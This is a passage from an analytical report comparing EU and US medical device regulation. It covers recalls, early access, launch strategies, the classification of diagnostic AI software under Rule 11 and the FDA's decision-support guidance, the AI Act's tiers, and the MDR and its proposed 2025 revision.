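AdvaMed, the American device manufacturers' trade association, paid the Boston Consulting Group to compare European and American recalls from 2005 to 2009. The consultants estimated about 105 high-risk recalls in the EU, close to the American total. As MedCity News reported, they concluded that the differences between the two systems "do not ultimately affect performance", and that Europe's recall rate might be slightly lower, since Europe probably approves more devices. Wolfe and Carome, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *Report critical of U.S. medical device approval process is flawed*, objected that the consultants'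 clients included many device companies.

The funding is a reason for caution, but the method has bigger problems. Europe had no central register of recalls, so the consultants counted notices from the few countries that published them and multiplied the count by 1.66 to cover the rest. Kramer and colleagues point out that nobody can check that factor, and that the two systems may have had different thresholds for a recall. The total could also easily hide a large difference among class III devices. In one American study from the same years, 71% of the most serious recalls involved devices from the 510(k) route, where the two systems differed least.

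Recalls are a poor measure of harm, including in Hwang's study, because a company recalls a device only after somebody notices the fault, reports it and connects it with other reports. Medtronic sold the Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, for three years before withdrawing it in 2007 because too many of the wires were breaking. By then the FDA had received 679 reports about it without identifying the specific problem. Doctors had published a series of cases three months before the withdrawal.

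European data are worse. Kramer and colleagues describe a British study in which researchers asked the makers of 192 withdrawn or recalled devices for their clinical data and the details of the fault, and four makers supplied them.

### The FDA's twelve examples

In January 2012 Jeffrey Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, said Europe's approach treated patients "as guinea pigs", and European health officials complained to the FDA's commissioner. Three months later the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, obtained an internal FDA report whose title called devices approved in Europe but not by the FDA "unsafe and ineffective". The centre's deputy director, William Maisel, defended the report, saying "This is the evidence" (Gaffney, 2012, *Internal FDA Report Slams European Regulation of Medical Devices as Ineffective*).

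The FDA's report covers 12 types of device, listed in Star Tribune's *Dubious devices?* (2012). They include a sealant for lung incisions, a breast implant, a glucose monitor, a valve for treating emphysema, more than 160 dermal fillers and at least a dozen brands of plug for a small hole in the heart. According to Grennan and Town, four of the 12 caused significant harm to patients, and the other eight would not have met the FDA's standard for effectiveness. So even in the FDA's own selection, most of the devices fell short on effectiveness, as one would expect from the difference between the two legal standards.

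The report is weak evidence about the two systems because the FDA chose the cases. The agency did not count the devices that Europeans received early and that worked well, or the devices that it approved and later regretted. Fierce Biotech's *FDA trashes European regulatory process* notes that the report also came at a convenient time, when Congress was debating a $595 million fee agreement between the FDA and the industry and lobbyists were holding up Europe as the model. Citeline's *FDA Will Not Broadly Release Report Criticizing EU Oversight* reports that the agency then decided not to circulate the document widely.

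Some of the 12 also look different in hindsight, because the FDA approved a heart plug of the listed kind in 2016 and the emphysema valve in 2018, after further trials. The FDA's refusal in 2012 may have been right on the evidence available then, but European patients had years of access to kinds of device that it eventually approved. A consultant's study in Kramer and colleagues' review also gives slight support to the European approvals. Of seven devices that the FDA rejected between 2002 and 2007, five had European approval, and the consultant found no safety problems reported for them in France, Germany or Britain. Kramer and colleagues call the sample extremely limited.

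### The value of getting a device early

Early access to a device can help patients a lot or not at all, and they often can't tell which until the trial ends. Europe approved the Watchman, a device that closes off a pouch in the heart where clots form, in 2005. The FDA turned it down in 2009 over safety concerns, asked for another trial and approved it in 2015. European patients who benefited from the device had access to it ten years before its US approval.

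Medtronic's Symplicity went the other way. It treats stubborn high blood pressure by destroying nerves around the arteries of the kidneys, and it received the CE mark in 2008 on the basis of a small safety study. In 2014 a trial of 535 patients for the FDA failed to meet its main goal for effectiveness, after Europeans had been having the procedure for six years. (A redesigned version won FDA approval in 2023.)

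Wild and colleagues could not see the evidence used to certify devices like these in Europe, because the certifiers, called notified bodies, kept it confidential. As a stand-in, they used the Austrian health ministry's assessments from one to three years after the CE mark. For most of the ten treatments they examined, the evidence was either a small randomised trial or a series of cases without a comparison group. The FDA usually had a large randomised trial for the same treatment. But it approved one graft for repairing the aorta seven years after Europe did, based on a study of 42 patients compared with earlier cases, which added little to the evidence Europe had.

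European approval also did not guarantee that patients could get a device, because health systems there decide separately whether to pay for it. In a 2012 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, the FDA officials Saptarshi Basu and John Hassenplug treated that decision as an extension of the review, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Counting both steps, American patients got innovative high-risk devices about as soon as patients in Britain and Italy and sooner than those in France and Germany, Citeline reported. The officials had an interest in defending their agency, but their point is sound. Where payment decisions come late, the difference in approval dates overstates the difference in when patients get treated.

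In an average month, 49% of the stents implanted in Europe were not yet available in the United States. Hwang's statement to TCTMD that European doctors essentially don't use devices that lack a proper trial and wait for the American results is therefore too strong for stents. But Grennan and Town did find that doctors were waiting to some extent. European use of stents that were going through American trials rose over their first two years on sale and became less erratic, while use of other stents stayed flat. European sales of a stent called CoStar, one of the FDA's 12 examples, collapsed when its trial showed that it was less effective than its rivals.

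Grennan and Town used an economic model of these effects to estimate how much testing would be best. They measured total surplus, roughly the value to patients and hospitals plus the makers' profits, minus the cost of the trials. The American rules were close to the optimum. If the model treats Europe in isolation, adding about 16 or 17 months of trials to its requirements would have raised surplus by 3.9% to 6.3%. But Europe was already learning from American trials for free. Once the model includes that, the gain falls to between 1.0% and 2.7%, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

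Europe's lighter standard relied partly on the FDA's extra testing. In the model, Europe would have lost 6.4% of surplus if the FDA had dropped that testing and Europe had changed nothing. A light regime loses less when most of the important products will also go through a strict one. The large majority of stents never entered the United States, though, so they came without information from the FDA's testing.

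The estimates depend on how much new stents varied in quality. If they had varied half as much, extra testing would have been worth almost nothing. The economists warn against applying their numbers to other products. They also could not estimate what safety checks are worth, because both regimes required similar ones. They considered letting products in early and studying them afterwards. If doctors learned as much from ordinary hospital use as from a clinical trial, at no extra cost, surplus could rise by up to 18%. In Europe at the time, they learned practically nothing this way, because nobody systematically collected the results.

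### Why firms chose Europe

In a survey of 204 American device makers, which Kramer and colleagues review, 85% called the European authorities predictable and 22% said the same of the FDA. Respondents estimated that bringing a device through premarket approval cost $94 million on average, including $75 million for FDA-related work. Trade groups paid for the survey, respondents were a small part of the industry, and the questions were not published, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Kramer and colleagues think the survey supports few legitimate conclusions. Still, the complaints about the FDA match what firms did. They launched devices that needed American trials earlier in Europe than in the United States, and launched other devices at about the same time in both.

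Grennan and Town note that prices and willingness to pay for new technology were lower in Europe, which made the United States the more attractive market, other things being equal. But like the hypothetical firm that started in the smaller market because its review was quicker, these companies gave up nothing by starting in Europe, since they could sell there while recruiting patients for the trials the FDA required.

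The stent data mostly count against a more damaging motive, that firms knew a device was poor and took it to Europe because its flaws would go unnoticed there. Firms and doctors seem to have been equally unsure about a stent when it entered the European market, and Johnson & Johnson bought CoStar before the trial in which it failed. The stents that companies put through American trials did look better from the start, so the weaker ones tended to stay in Europe. But many makers of the weaker stents had no American sales force, so they had little reason to pay for an American trial, however honest they were about their products.

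Other devices may be different, but there is little research on them. Of the 139 studies of medical devices that Damkjær and colleagues reviewed, five covered both the FDA and the EU. One of the researchers they cite asked a notified body for clinical data and was told that its client, the manufacturer, considered the data commercially sensitive. If a firm did choose Europe to avoid a trial it expected to fail, the evidence is probably in confidential files like these.

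## Diagnostic AI software classified differently in Europe and the United States

Diagnostic software rarely needs the large trials that kept new heart implants out of American hospitals for years. Its makers still tended to reach Europe first, but only by months. In *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) searched national registers, news archives and company websites for devices based on machine learning that entered either market between January 2015 and March 2020. They found 222 in the United States and 240 in Europe, more than half of them for radiology in each market. The study period ended more than a year before the MDR applied, so the findings describe the earlier European rules.

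Of these devices, 124 were authorised in both markets. The CE mark came first for 80 and American authorisation for 44. For the 116 that took the FDA's 510(k) route, Europe's median lead was 137 days. After adjusting for the maker's country and size, the medical specialty, the intended user and the American route, the researchers estimated the lead at 166 days. That is longer than the one month that Hwang and colleagues found for 510(k) devices in general, and far shorter than the five years for high-risk implants.

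Muehlematter and colleagues suggest that Europe's less rigorous review may explain its lead, though they add that the question needs more analysis. They support the suggestion with the FDA's 2012 list of 12 bad European devices, which predates every product in their sample. A difference in review time is at least as plausible an explanation. Of the 240 European devices, 85 (35%) were in class I and needed no outside review, while an FDA review takes months. Like the invented firm that filed in two countries on the same day, the makers of those 85 could have reached Europe first without choosing an order. The statistical adjustment covered the American route but not the European class, so the study cannot show how much of the lead came from class I products.

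Ninety-eight products had only American authorisation and 116 had only the CE mark. Big companies made 31% of the devices that reached both markets and less than 10% of the others, which suggests that many small firms lacked the staff or money for two applications. Some of the 116 may also have been on sale in the United States without appearing in any FDA file, because American law has exempted certain medical software since late 2016.

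### Class and the maker's country

In Europe, a device's risk class varied with where its maker was based. English companies had more class I devices, and Israeli companies more class IIa devices, than chance would predict. Muehlematter and colleagues think this might be because makers could choose among certifiers, called notified bodies, that classified devices by different standards.

That explanation doesn't fit the English result well, because notified bodies don't review class I devices. At most, a lenient notified body could have told a maker that asked that its product belonged in class I. The researchers also recorded each maker's country but not its notified body, so a link between country and class is weak evidence about notified bodies, even in the higher classes.

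The search method may have produced part of the pattern. The researchers found 150 of the 240 European products in the device registers of six countries, including Britain. The old directive required makers to register class I devices with their home country's authority, but it let each country decide whether to collect the same information about higher classes. A search of the British register would therefore find British class I software more easily than British class IIa software. The products may also have differed. Neurological software was in class I more often than expected, and radiology software was in class IIa more often than expected. The study compared class with country and with specialty separately.

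English makers may still have classified their software too low. A company that wanted to avoid review could have declared its product class I and waited to see whether a national authority objected. That would be classification shopping rather than certifier shopping, and detecting it would require rereading the labels of the 85 class I products and classifying each one again.

Europe sometimes classified software more strictly than the United States did. Two programs that process heart scans were in class III in Europe, while a similar American product, Arterys's Cardio AI, went through 510(k). Similar products also took different routes within the United States. Two aids for finding breast abnormalities needed the FDA's premarket approval, but MammoScreen, which also helps radiologists look for breast cancer, needed only 510(k) clearance.

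### A program that sorts patients with back pain

Suppose a company sells a program for patients with long-standing back pain. The program uses the patient's history, symptom duration and the doctor's findings to recommend either conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon.

In Europe before May 2021, the maker would probably have put this program in class I. The old directives had no classification rule for diagnostic software, and powered devices that no specific rule covered fell into class I by default.

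Rule 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the MDR, largely closed that route. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Other software is class I, but the law firm Gleiss Lutz says this category includes virtually no medical software. The back-pain program belongs in class IIa or, since it sends people to surgeons, arguably in IIb, and its maker needs a notified body in either case.

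The change had a long lead time. A maker that signed its class I declaration before May 26, 2021 may keep selling that product until the end of 2028 if it makes no significant change to the design or intended purpose and meets certain other conditions. Companies with nearly finished software had a good reason to declare it before the May 2021 deadline. A rush of class I declarations in early 2021 would be decent evidence that firms were responding to the classification, but Muehlematter's data end too early to show one.

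### When the same program is not a device

In the United States the maker may not need to see a regulator at all. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, explains the four conditions that a program must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern of repeated measurements from a sensor.
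- It works from medical information such as symptoms, single test results, discharge summaries and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient, and does not replace the professional's judgment.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

The back-pain program nearly meets all four conditions, but falls short on the third because the FDA treats a single specific recommendation as a directive, not as support. Until January 2026, that could have made the program a device. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It gives sorting chronic back-pain patients as an example.

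Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) traces the change to complaints, including from the chairman of the Senate's health committee, that the FDA's 2022 version imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The FDA released the new version on January 6 and reissued it on January 29 with a minor correction. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for a change of this size.

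A promise not to enforce device rules gives less protection than an exemption. Software that meets all four conditions is not a device, and the FDA would need a formal order to bring it back under device law. The back-pain program is still legally a device. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against it, but a later commissioner could reverse that by rewriting the guidance.

Small changes bring the program back under full regulation. If it advises on patients with acute back pain after an accident, the FDA treats it as a device, because a doctor in a hurry tends to follow the computer and has no time to check its reasoning. Likewise, the FDA regulates a program that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test if the prediction is for the next 24 hours, but not if it concerns the future in general. The FDA also regulates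 stroke triage software, even when it reads only the radiologist's written report and not the scan.

A program that analyses scans is also a device, even when the decision it informs is not urgent. A back-pain program that analysed the patient's spinal images would most likely be in class II and go through 510(k), the route taken by 92% of the American devices in Muehlematter's sample.

| Version of the program | EU before May 2021 | EU under Rule 11 | United States in 2026 |
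|---|---|---|---|
| Reads notes, chronic pain | Probably class I | Class IIa or IIb | FDA does not enforce device rules |
| Also analyses spinal scans | Class I or IIa | Class IIa or IIb | Device, probably class II |
| Reads notes, emergency patients | Class I or IIa | Class IIb or III | Device |

The maker's wording matters less here than it did for the hypothetical firm that stopped claiming to detect tumours. Under the American rules, software that analyses an image fails the first condition for exemption whether it is labelled as a tool for diagnosis or for ordering the queue of scans. To avoid device law, the maker has to change the product, for instance by having a radiologist read the scan and type in the findings. This changes more than the label, because a trained person has now looked at the image. The stated urgency of use is easier to manipulate, since a company could describe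 its program as a tool for routine appointments while knowing that emergency departments use it.

The fourth condition gives makers a reason to explain more, since doing so can keep their software from being regulated as a device. Among the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It is a device only because the maker does not tell doctors which information the software uses, how it separated training data from test data, or what drove each recommendation. Disclosing these things is easy for a simple scoring formula, but the maker of a large neural network may not be able to name the key variables behind a particular recommendation.

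Researchers cannot easily count the companies that have redesigned or relabelled software to fit the exemption, because a product outside device law needs no FDA clearance and does not appear in the agency's database. The January 2026 change would make a good test, since it changed the rule in the United States but not in Europe. Researchers would have to find the products through hospital purchasing records or company websites, as Muehlematter and colleagues partly did for Europe.

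### The proposal to rewrite Rule 11

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification of device law (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation*, 2025). The new wording would reverse the default by placing software that confers a clinical benefit and is used for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring in class I unless it meets an exception. The exceptions depend on how serious the patient's situation is and on whether the software drives the doctor's decision or merely informs it.

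Lawyers disagree about what the proposed amendment would do. Gleiss Lutz calls it a fundamental change that would make class I the general rule. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) also expects lower classes for some software and describes avoiding notified-body assessment as the main benefit. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, however, argues that the amendment mostly confirms what industry already assumes and that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above.

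The disagreement comes from the drafting. The exceptions cover software for a disease "in a critical situation" (class III), "in a serious situation" (class IIb) and "in a non-serious situation" (class IIa). Read literally, they cover every situation and leave nothing in class I. But the same text separately covers software that drives or informs decisions in critical and serious situations. The Commission may therefore have meant the "non-serious" exception to cover only software that itself diagnoses or treats, leaving in class I software that only guides a doctor in a non-serious case. The wording follows international software categories that distinguish between diagnosing or treating and guiding a doctor.

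The back-pain program would be in class IIa on the first reading, but it could be in class I on the second if long-standing back pain counts as non-serious and the program only advises the doctor. Two careful makers could therefore reach different answers, and no notified body would review a maker's choice of class I. As drafted, the proposal gives firms more room for classification shopping than the current rule does, although speakers at an industry conference in February 2026 presented it as a clarification (Al-Faruque, *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification*, 2026).

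The rule had not changed by mid-2026, when Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance* (2026) still described it as a proposal.

### From device class to AI Act tier

A device's class also determines how it is regulated under the AI Act. Article 6 classes AI that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to assess the product, as it does for class IIa and above. Makers of class IIa software must therefore satisfy a notified body and, in time, meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, while makers of class I software normally avoid both.

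Of the 240 European devices in Muehlematter's figures, at least 125 were in class IIa or higher and would have been high-risk under this test, while the 85 in class I would not. The rest were laboratory tests or had no recorded class. Rule 11 has since moved most class I software into higher classes. The new wording could move some of it down again, and Covington's *European Commission Announces Long-Awaited Proposal to Simplify EU Medical Device Regulations* (2025) notes that this could reduce the number of AI devices that count as high-risk.

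The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the link between class and tier in place. Lawmakers removed machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly, but kept medical devices on it.

Some of the other amendments help device makers less than they appear to. One narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used only for convenience or efficiency. This may help the maker of a scanner with a built-in scheduling assistant, but it makes no difference to the back-pain program, which is a device in its own right. The amending law also clarifies that makers who put AI in a product can still assess the product themselves against agreed standards where the product's own law allows it, but device law does not allow this for software in class IIa or above.

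The Act will apply to a device already on the market when the high-risk duties start in August 2028 only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A maker can therefore postpone the AI duties by launching before August 2028 and leaving the design alone. This strategy depends on when a product launches instead of which country it launches in first, and it can hold back medical software, which improves through updates.

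A shortage of certifiers could put makers in class IIa at a further disadvantage. Notified bodies that already assess devices may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026. When that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties begin, they will also need a designation under the AI Act, although the amended law lets them use a single application where device law provides for one. If those designations run late, a maker in class IIa could wait longer for a certificate while a competitor that chose class I keeps selling.

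Emergency triage is an exception because the AI Act lists it separately as a high-risk use. A program that ranks patients in an emergency department is therefore high-risk even if its maker puts it in class I. The duties for these systems start eight months earlier. The maker of the back-pain program can avoid the listing by staying out of emergency care, which also keeps the program outside FDA oversight.

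The Commission's device proposal would also loosen the connection, by making device law the main framework for AI in medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the argument over overlapping rules is likely to continue there. Machinery is an example of such an arrangement. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to it directly, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

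If the EU adopted the proposal and read the new Rule 11 generously, the back-pain program would not need a notified body or be subject to high-risk duties. Its maker would still have to meet the basic requirements of EU device law, whereas the FDA does not currently enforce such requirements for the American version. Most of the difference between the two markets would disappear without the maker changing the software, its label or its launch plan.

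## The stricter European device law of 2017 and the move to launching in the United States first

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) tightened European law in many ways, including through Rule 11, which moved most diagnostic software out of class I. Until then Europe had been the quicker of the two big markets, and most makers of new implants launched there first. If lighter rules drew them there, a stricter law should have sent some of them elsewhere. Survey answers suggest that it did, but the firms surveyed wanted the law changed, and approval records show that American-first launches were rising years before the MDR applied.

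### What the law raised

Under the old directives, the maker of an implant could often avoid a clinical trial by arguing that its device was equivalent to a competitor's and citing the competitor's published results. Article 61 of the MDR requires makers of implants and class III devices to run their own clinical investigations, with limited exceptions. To rely on a competitor's device, a maker now needs a contract giving it access to the competitor's technical file, which few competitors have reason to sign. Sutures, dental fillings and ten other well-established technologies face lighter requirements, and the EU has not added to that list since 2017.

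The 2017 law also tightened the rules for some products. Surgical mesh, the kind of implant the mandarin net imitated, moved from class IIb to class III. Reusable surgical instruments stayed in class I, but their makers now need a notified body to check the instructions for cleaning and sterilising them. Dermal fillers came under device law even when their only purpose is cosmetic.

The MDR also covered products that doctors had used for decades, so every maker with a certificate under the directives needed a new one. There were 25,034 such certificates, and very few notified bodies had permission to issue the replacements when the law took effect.

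MedTech Europe (2024), the industry's European trade association, surveyed 138 device makers in April and May 2024. They reported that certification took an average of 19.5 months for a maker's quality system and 21.8 months for a device's technical documentation. Only about half of that time was spent reviewing documents. The rest passed before the review began or between the end of the review and the issue of the certificate. The FDA's review of high-risk devices took a median of just under a year, not counting the trials before it.

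Manufacturers caused some of the delay. According to the European Commission's 2025 evaluation of the law, manufacturers and notified bodies each account for about half of the certification time. In a survey for the evaluation, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate.

The cost figures are less reliable, but data from the Commission and MedTech Europe both indicate that notified body fees are a small part of what the law costs a manufacturer. Manufacturers told the Commission that their first quality-system certificate cost about €642,000 on average, including their own staff. Notified bodies reported charging about €43,000 for one, or roughly 7% of that sum. MedTech Europe's members also attributed 7% of their first-year costs to notified body fees, and 90% to staff. But MedTech Europe's average fee for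 a quality-system certificate is €137,000, about three times what notified bodies reported. Its members put the staff cost of getting one device's technical documentation through certification at €3.4 million, while the Commission's respondents gave about €617,000 as the full cost of a first product certificate. The Commission had only 14 answers to that question, and MedTech Europe warned that its own figures varied widely.

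### Deadlines that kept moving

The EU adopted the MDR in April 2017, to apply from May 26, 2020. A month before that date, with hospitals and regulators overwhelmed by the pandemic, lawmakers postponed it by a year. Devices with certificates under the directives could stay on sale until May 2024. In March 2023, with too few notified bodies and many manufacturers unprepared, lawmakers moved that deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class, for makers that applied for a new certificate by May 2024 and met some other conditions. They also dropped a rule that would have forced suppliers to throw away safe stock. Lawmakers have extended the deadlines in the parallel law on laboratory tests twice, and the last is now the end of 2029.

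The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend both laws, describes the repeated extensions as a short-term measure that could not fix the underlying problems.

The extensions helped only products that were already on sale. A new device has had to meet the MDR in full since May 2021, while an older competitor could stay on the market under its old certificate as long as its maker did not change the design significantly. The law therefore burdened new devices most, and those are the products for which a maker can still choose where to launch. The maker of an old hip implant could keep selling it while waiting for the next extension, but a start-up with a new implant could only wait without any sales or file in the United States.

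### Where firms say they launch first

MedTech Europe asked 138 manufacturers which market they preferred for a first launch before the MDR applied and which they preferred afterwards. It presented the answers to Europe's device regulators in October 2024, in its slides *European Regulations on Medical Technologies*.

| Preferred market for first launch | 64 large firms, before | 64 large firms, after | 74 smaller firms, before | 74 smaller firms, after |
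|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 72% | 39% | 77% | 58% |
| United States | 14% | 44% | 13% | 23% |
| Elsewhere | 14% | 17% | 9% | 19% |

Of the 138 firms, 103 preferred the EU before the MDR and 68 did afterwards. The number preferring the United States rose from 19 to 45, and the other nine firms the EU lost switched to preferring places such as Britain, Canada and Australia. MedTech Europe reported the EU's drops among large and smaller firms as "33%" and "19%", but these are percentage points. The number of large firms preferring the EU fell by nearly half, and the number of smaller ones by a quarter.

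There are several reasons to discount these numbers. MedTech Europe was asking for changes to the law while it collected the data, and respondents who wanted those changes had a reason to say that the law was driving launches away. The "before" column is what people remembered in 2024 about their plans three or more years earlier. The question was about preference, so the table doesn't show where anyone actually filed. A company that launches one device a decade also counts as much as one that launches twenty.

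The sample may also be biased in the opposite direction, because 93% of respondents had already moved at least part of their product range to the MDR. An American company that looked at the new law and decided never to enter Europe would probably not be included.

Even so, lobbying alone probably did not produce a change this big. The survey also found that large firms moved away from the EU much more than small ones did. A lobbyist would not have invented that result, because the EU's standard complaint about the MDR, which MedTech Europe shares, is that it hurts small firms most. Large firms may have had more freedom to move. A big manufacturer already has American salespeople and staff who know the FDA, while many of the smaller stent makers that stayed in Europe a decade earlier had neither.

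### The American trend began earlier

The approval records weaken the case that the MDR caused the rise in American-first launches. Kadakia and colleagues found that the rise ran from 2013 to 2023, and the law can't have caused the early part of it. A device that the FDA approved in 2018 or 2019 had usually been through years of trials, which its maker planned before the MDR existed in its final form and well before anybody knew how slow the new certificates would be.

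The 2017 law could have affected the last two or three years of the records. Suppose a company was running an American trial and expected a European certificate in 2021, two years before the FDA's decision. If the certificate took until 2024, the device would have launched first in the United States even though the company had not changed its American plans. Records that stop in 2023 can show only the start of that effect, so a count of launches up to 2026 would be a much better test.

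The FDA was also trying to attract first launches over the same years, so part of what firms told MedTech Europe may reflect a friendlier FDA rather than the stricter MDR.

Both kinds of evidence are consistent with firms choosing where to launch based on speed and predictability. In the older industry survey, American device makers rated the European authorities far more predictable than the FDA. The Commission's more recent evaluation reports that first launches are increasingly shifting abroad, particularly to the United States, because companies see US procedures as faster, more predictable and cheaper for small firms. This finding is based on consultation replies, position papers and a stakeholder survey, so it mostly repeats what companies say and does not independently confirm MedTech Europe's numbers.

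Firms that launch high-risk implants in the United States first are choosing a demanding reviewer rather than looking for weak rules, since the FDA still requires evidence that an implant is effective. They behave like the invented firm with two markets, which started in the larger one once both reviews were slow. The motive is less clear for products that take the FDA's lighter 510(k) route, or for software that the FDA has chosen not to regulate, because the American rules for these may now be both quicker and less strict. MedTech Europe did not break its survey answers down by risk class.

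### Availability and safety under the MDR

The MDR would harm patients in Europe if it caused useful devices to disappear or arrive late. The Commission concluded that it could not credibly estimate the law's effect on availability, because nobody knows how many devices were on sale before it and the EU's database is incomplete.

Evidence on device supply is incomplete. In MedTech Europe's survey, 52% of companies making devices for rare conditions planned to move all of those devices to the new law, and 29% planned to move none. About 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages, but the pandemic and broken supply chains also caused shortages. Since January 2025, manufacturers have had to warn regulators before they stop supplying a device if patients could be harmed. The Commission had received 40 such warnings when it wrote the evaluation, about a third of them for devices with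 no alternative. National authorities had also used an emergency power 750 times to allow a device without the normal certificate, sometimes for the same device in several countries.

The European market has grown by about 6% a year, and the number of device patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024. Applications to run clinical studies have held steady. These figures give no sign of a collapse, but they don't measure whether new devices, such as heart valves, reached Europe years later than the United States.

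The 10,554 new certificates issued by October 2024 were only about two-fifths of the number under the directives, so the transition is further behind than the evaluation implies when it calls the two numbers comparable. Progress varies widely among notified bodies, the organizations that certify devices. Of 50, 14 said that fewer than a quarter of their clients had all the certificates they wanted, and another 14 said that more than three-quarters did.

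The law's effect on safety in Europe is the hardest to measure. Between 2022 and 2024, reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% and manufacturers' periodic safety reports by more than 30%, but corrective actions such as recalls rose by only about 1%. The Commission says it can't tell whether the increase in reports means more faults or more frequent reporting of the same faults. National authorities now test over eight times as many product samples as they did before the law applied. Monitoring after sale was the only one of the evaluation's five headings under which the MDR received a positive score.

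Opinion was also split. In the public consultation, 46% of respondents agreed that the MDR had helped protect patients' health. In a separate call for evidence, 253 replies discussed safety, and 89 of them said it had not yet improved. Many of these respondents had a commercial stake in the answer.

The costs of a strict device law come early and fall on companies, which record them and have a trade association to represent them. The injuries it prevents are harder to count, because the people spared never learn that they were at risk. The Commission has no estimate of how many injuries the MDR has prevented, and could hardly produce one while most devices in use still rely on old certificates. Lawmakers are therefore revising the law with much better information about its costs than about its effects.

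### The proposal to relax the law

Political pressure to revise the MDR grew quickly in late 2024. On October 23, nine days after MedTech Europe presented its slides to regulators, the European Parliament passed a resolution on the "urgent need" to revise the law. In November nine governments, including those of France and Germany, sent the other member states a joint paper on necessary reforms. The Commission had already begun its evaluation of the MDR, which was legally due by May 2027. It published the evaluation together with its proposal to revise the law on December 16, 2025.

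Trevino's column *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists the most discussed parts of the reform. The proposal would lower the class of certain devices, end the five-year renewal of certificates, create special routes for breakthrough devices and set predictable timetables for notified bodies. It would also give the European Medicines Agency a larger role. The agency would monitor shortages, and there would be a list of critical devices, according to EPR's *European Commission proposes a Regulation to simplify rules*.

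In its slides, MedTech Europe had asked for predictable timelines, a faster route for breakthrough products and a new approach to renewals, and the proposal contains all three. The association also wanted a single body to run the whole system, but the Commission kept the existing arrangement, in which each member state is responsible for its own notified bodies. Hospitals, doctors and national governments had asked for some of the same changes, so the overlap does not prove that the industry dictated the reform.

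Part of the Commission's proposal would have outside experts help monitor notified bodies after designation, which each government now does alone. That would make it harder for a government to shelter a lenient notified body.

Notified bodies object to much of the rest of the proposal. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* that their association, Team-NB, sent comments to the Commission in April 2026. Team-NB supports the aim of preventing shortages, but it listed the checks that the proposal would cut: sampling of technical files, routine and unannounced audits, reviews of safety reports, and recertification. Unannounced audits are the check suited to a fraud like PIP's. Team-NB argued that, together, the cuts would leave less oversight than the directives required, in a system that mostly reacts to harm after it has happened.

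Team-NB's director, Françoise Schlemmer, also questioned how much money the cuts would save. She put the notified bodies' activities at less than 0.3% of the EU device market, which the Commission estimates at €170 billion, so they come to about €500 million a year. Halving them would save at most €250 million. This count is too narrow, as she partly conceded, because manufacturers spend far more on preparing for audits and reports than on the certifier's fee. If fees are only about 7% of the cost of certification, dropping a check may save manufacturers several times the certifier's fee for it.

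Certifiers also earn their living from these checks. Schlemmer said that they have doubled their auditors since 2017, that manufacturers are now holding back applications in the hope of lighter rules, and that some smaller notified bodies could go bankrupt. Her members have an obvious interest in this warning, but it also points to a risk she did not mention. The shortage that probably limited certifier shopping is over, and the proposal would arrive when certifiers with idle auditors and unpaid bills have a strong incentive to please their clients.

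The health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, told the Parliament's health committee that there would be "no compromise on safety", according to EU Reporter's *Let me be very clear, there will be no compromise on safety*. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil groups, backed the plan in its *Proposal for a Regulation*, on condition that simpler rules do not lead notified bodies to diverge further.

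By early December 2026 the health committee had adopted its position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* describes a position that kept most of the Commission's text with some changes. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament was due to vote in December. Parliament and the national governments must then agree on a single text. Until they do, a company planning a 2028 launch can't know which version of the European rules will apply to its device, and the United States keeps at least part of the advantage that the reform is meant to remove.

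## Shared classification rules and shared audits among device regulators

Even once the EU settles its device law, manufacturers will face different risk classes and reviewers in the United States, Japan and Australia. Regulators have tried for more than thirty years to narrow these differences by writing model rules, sharing factory audits and accepting one another's certificates. The shared audits have probably saved manufacturers the most work. Risk classes have converged much less, and there is hardly any evidence that these efforts changed where firms launch their devices.

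### Model rules for risk classes

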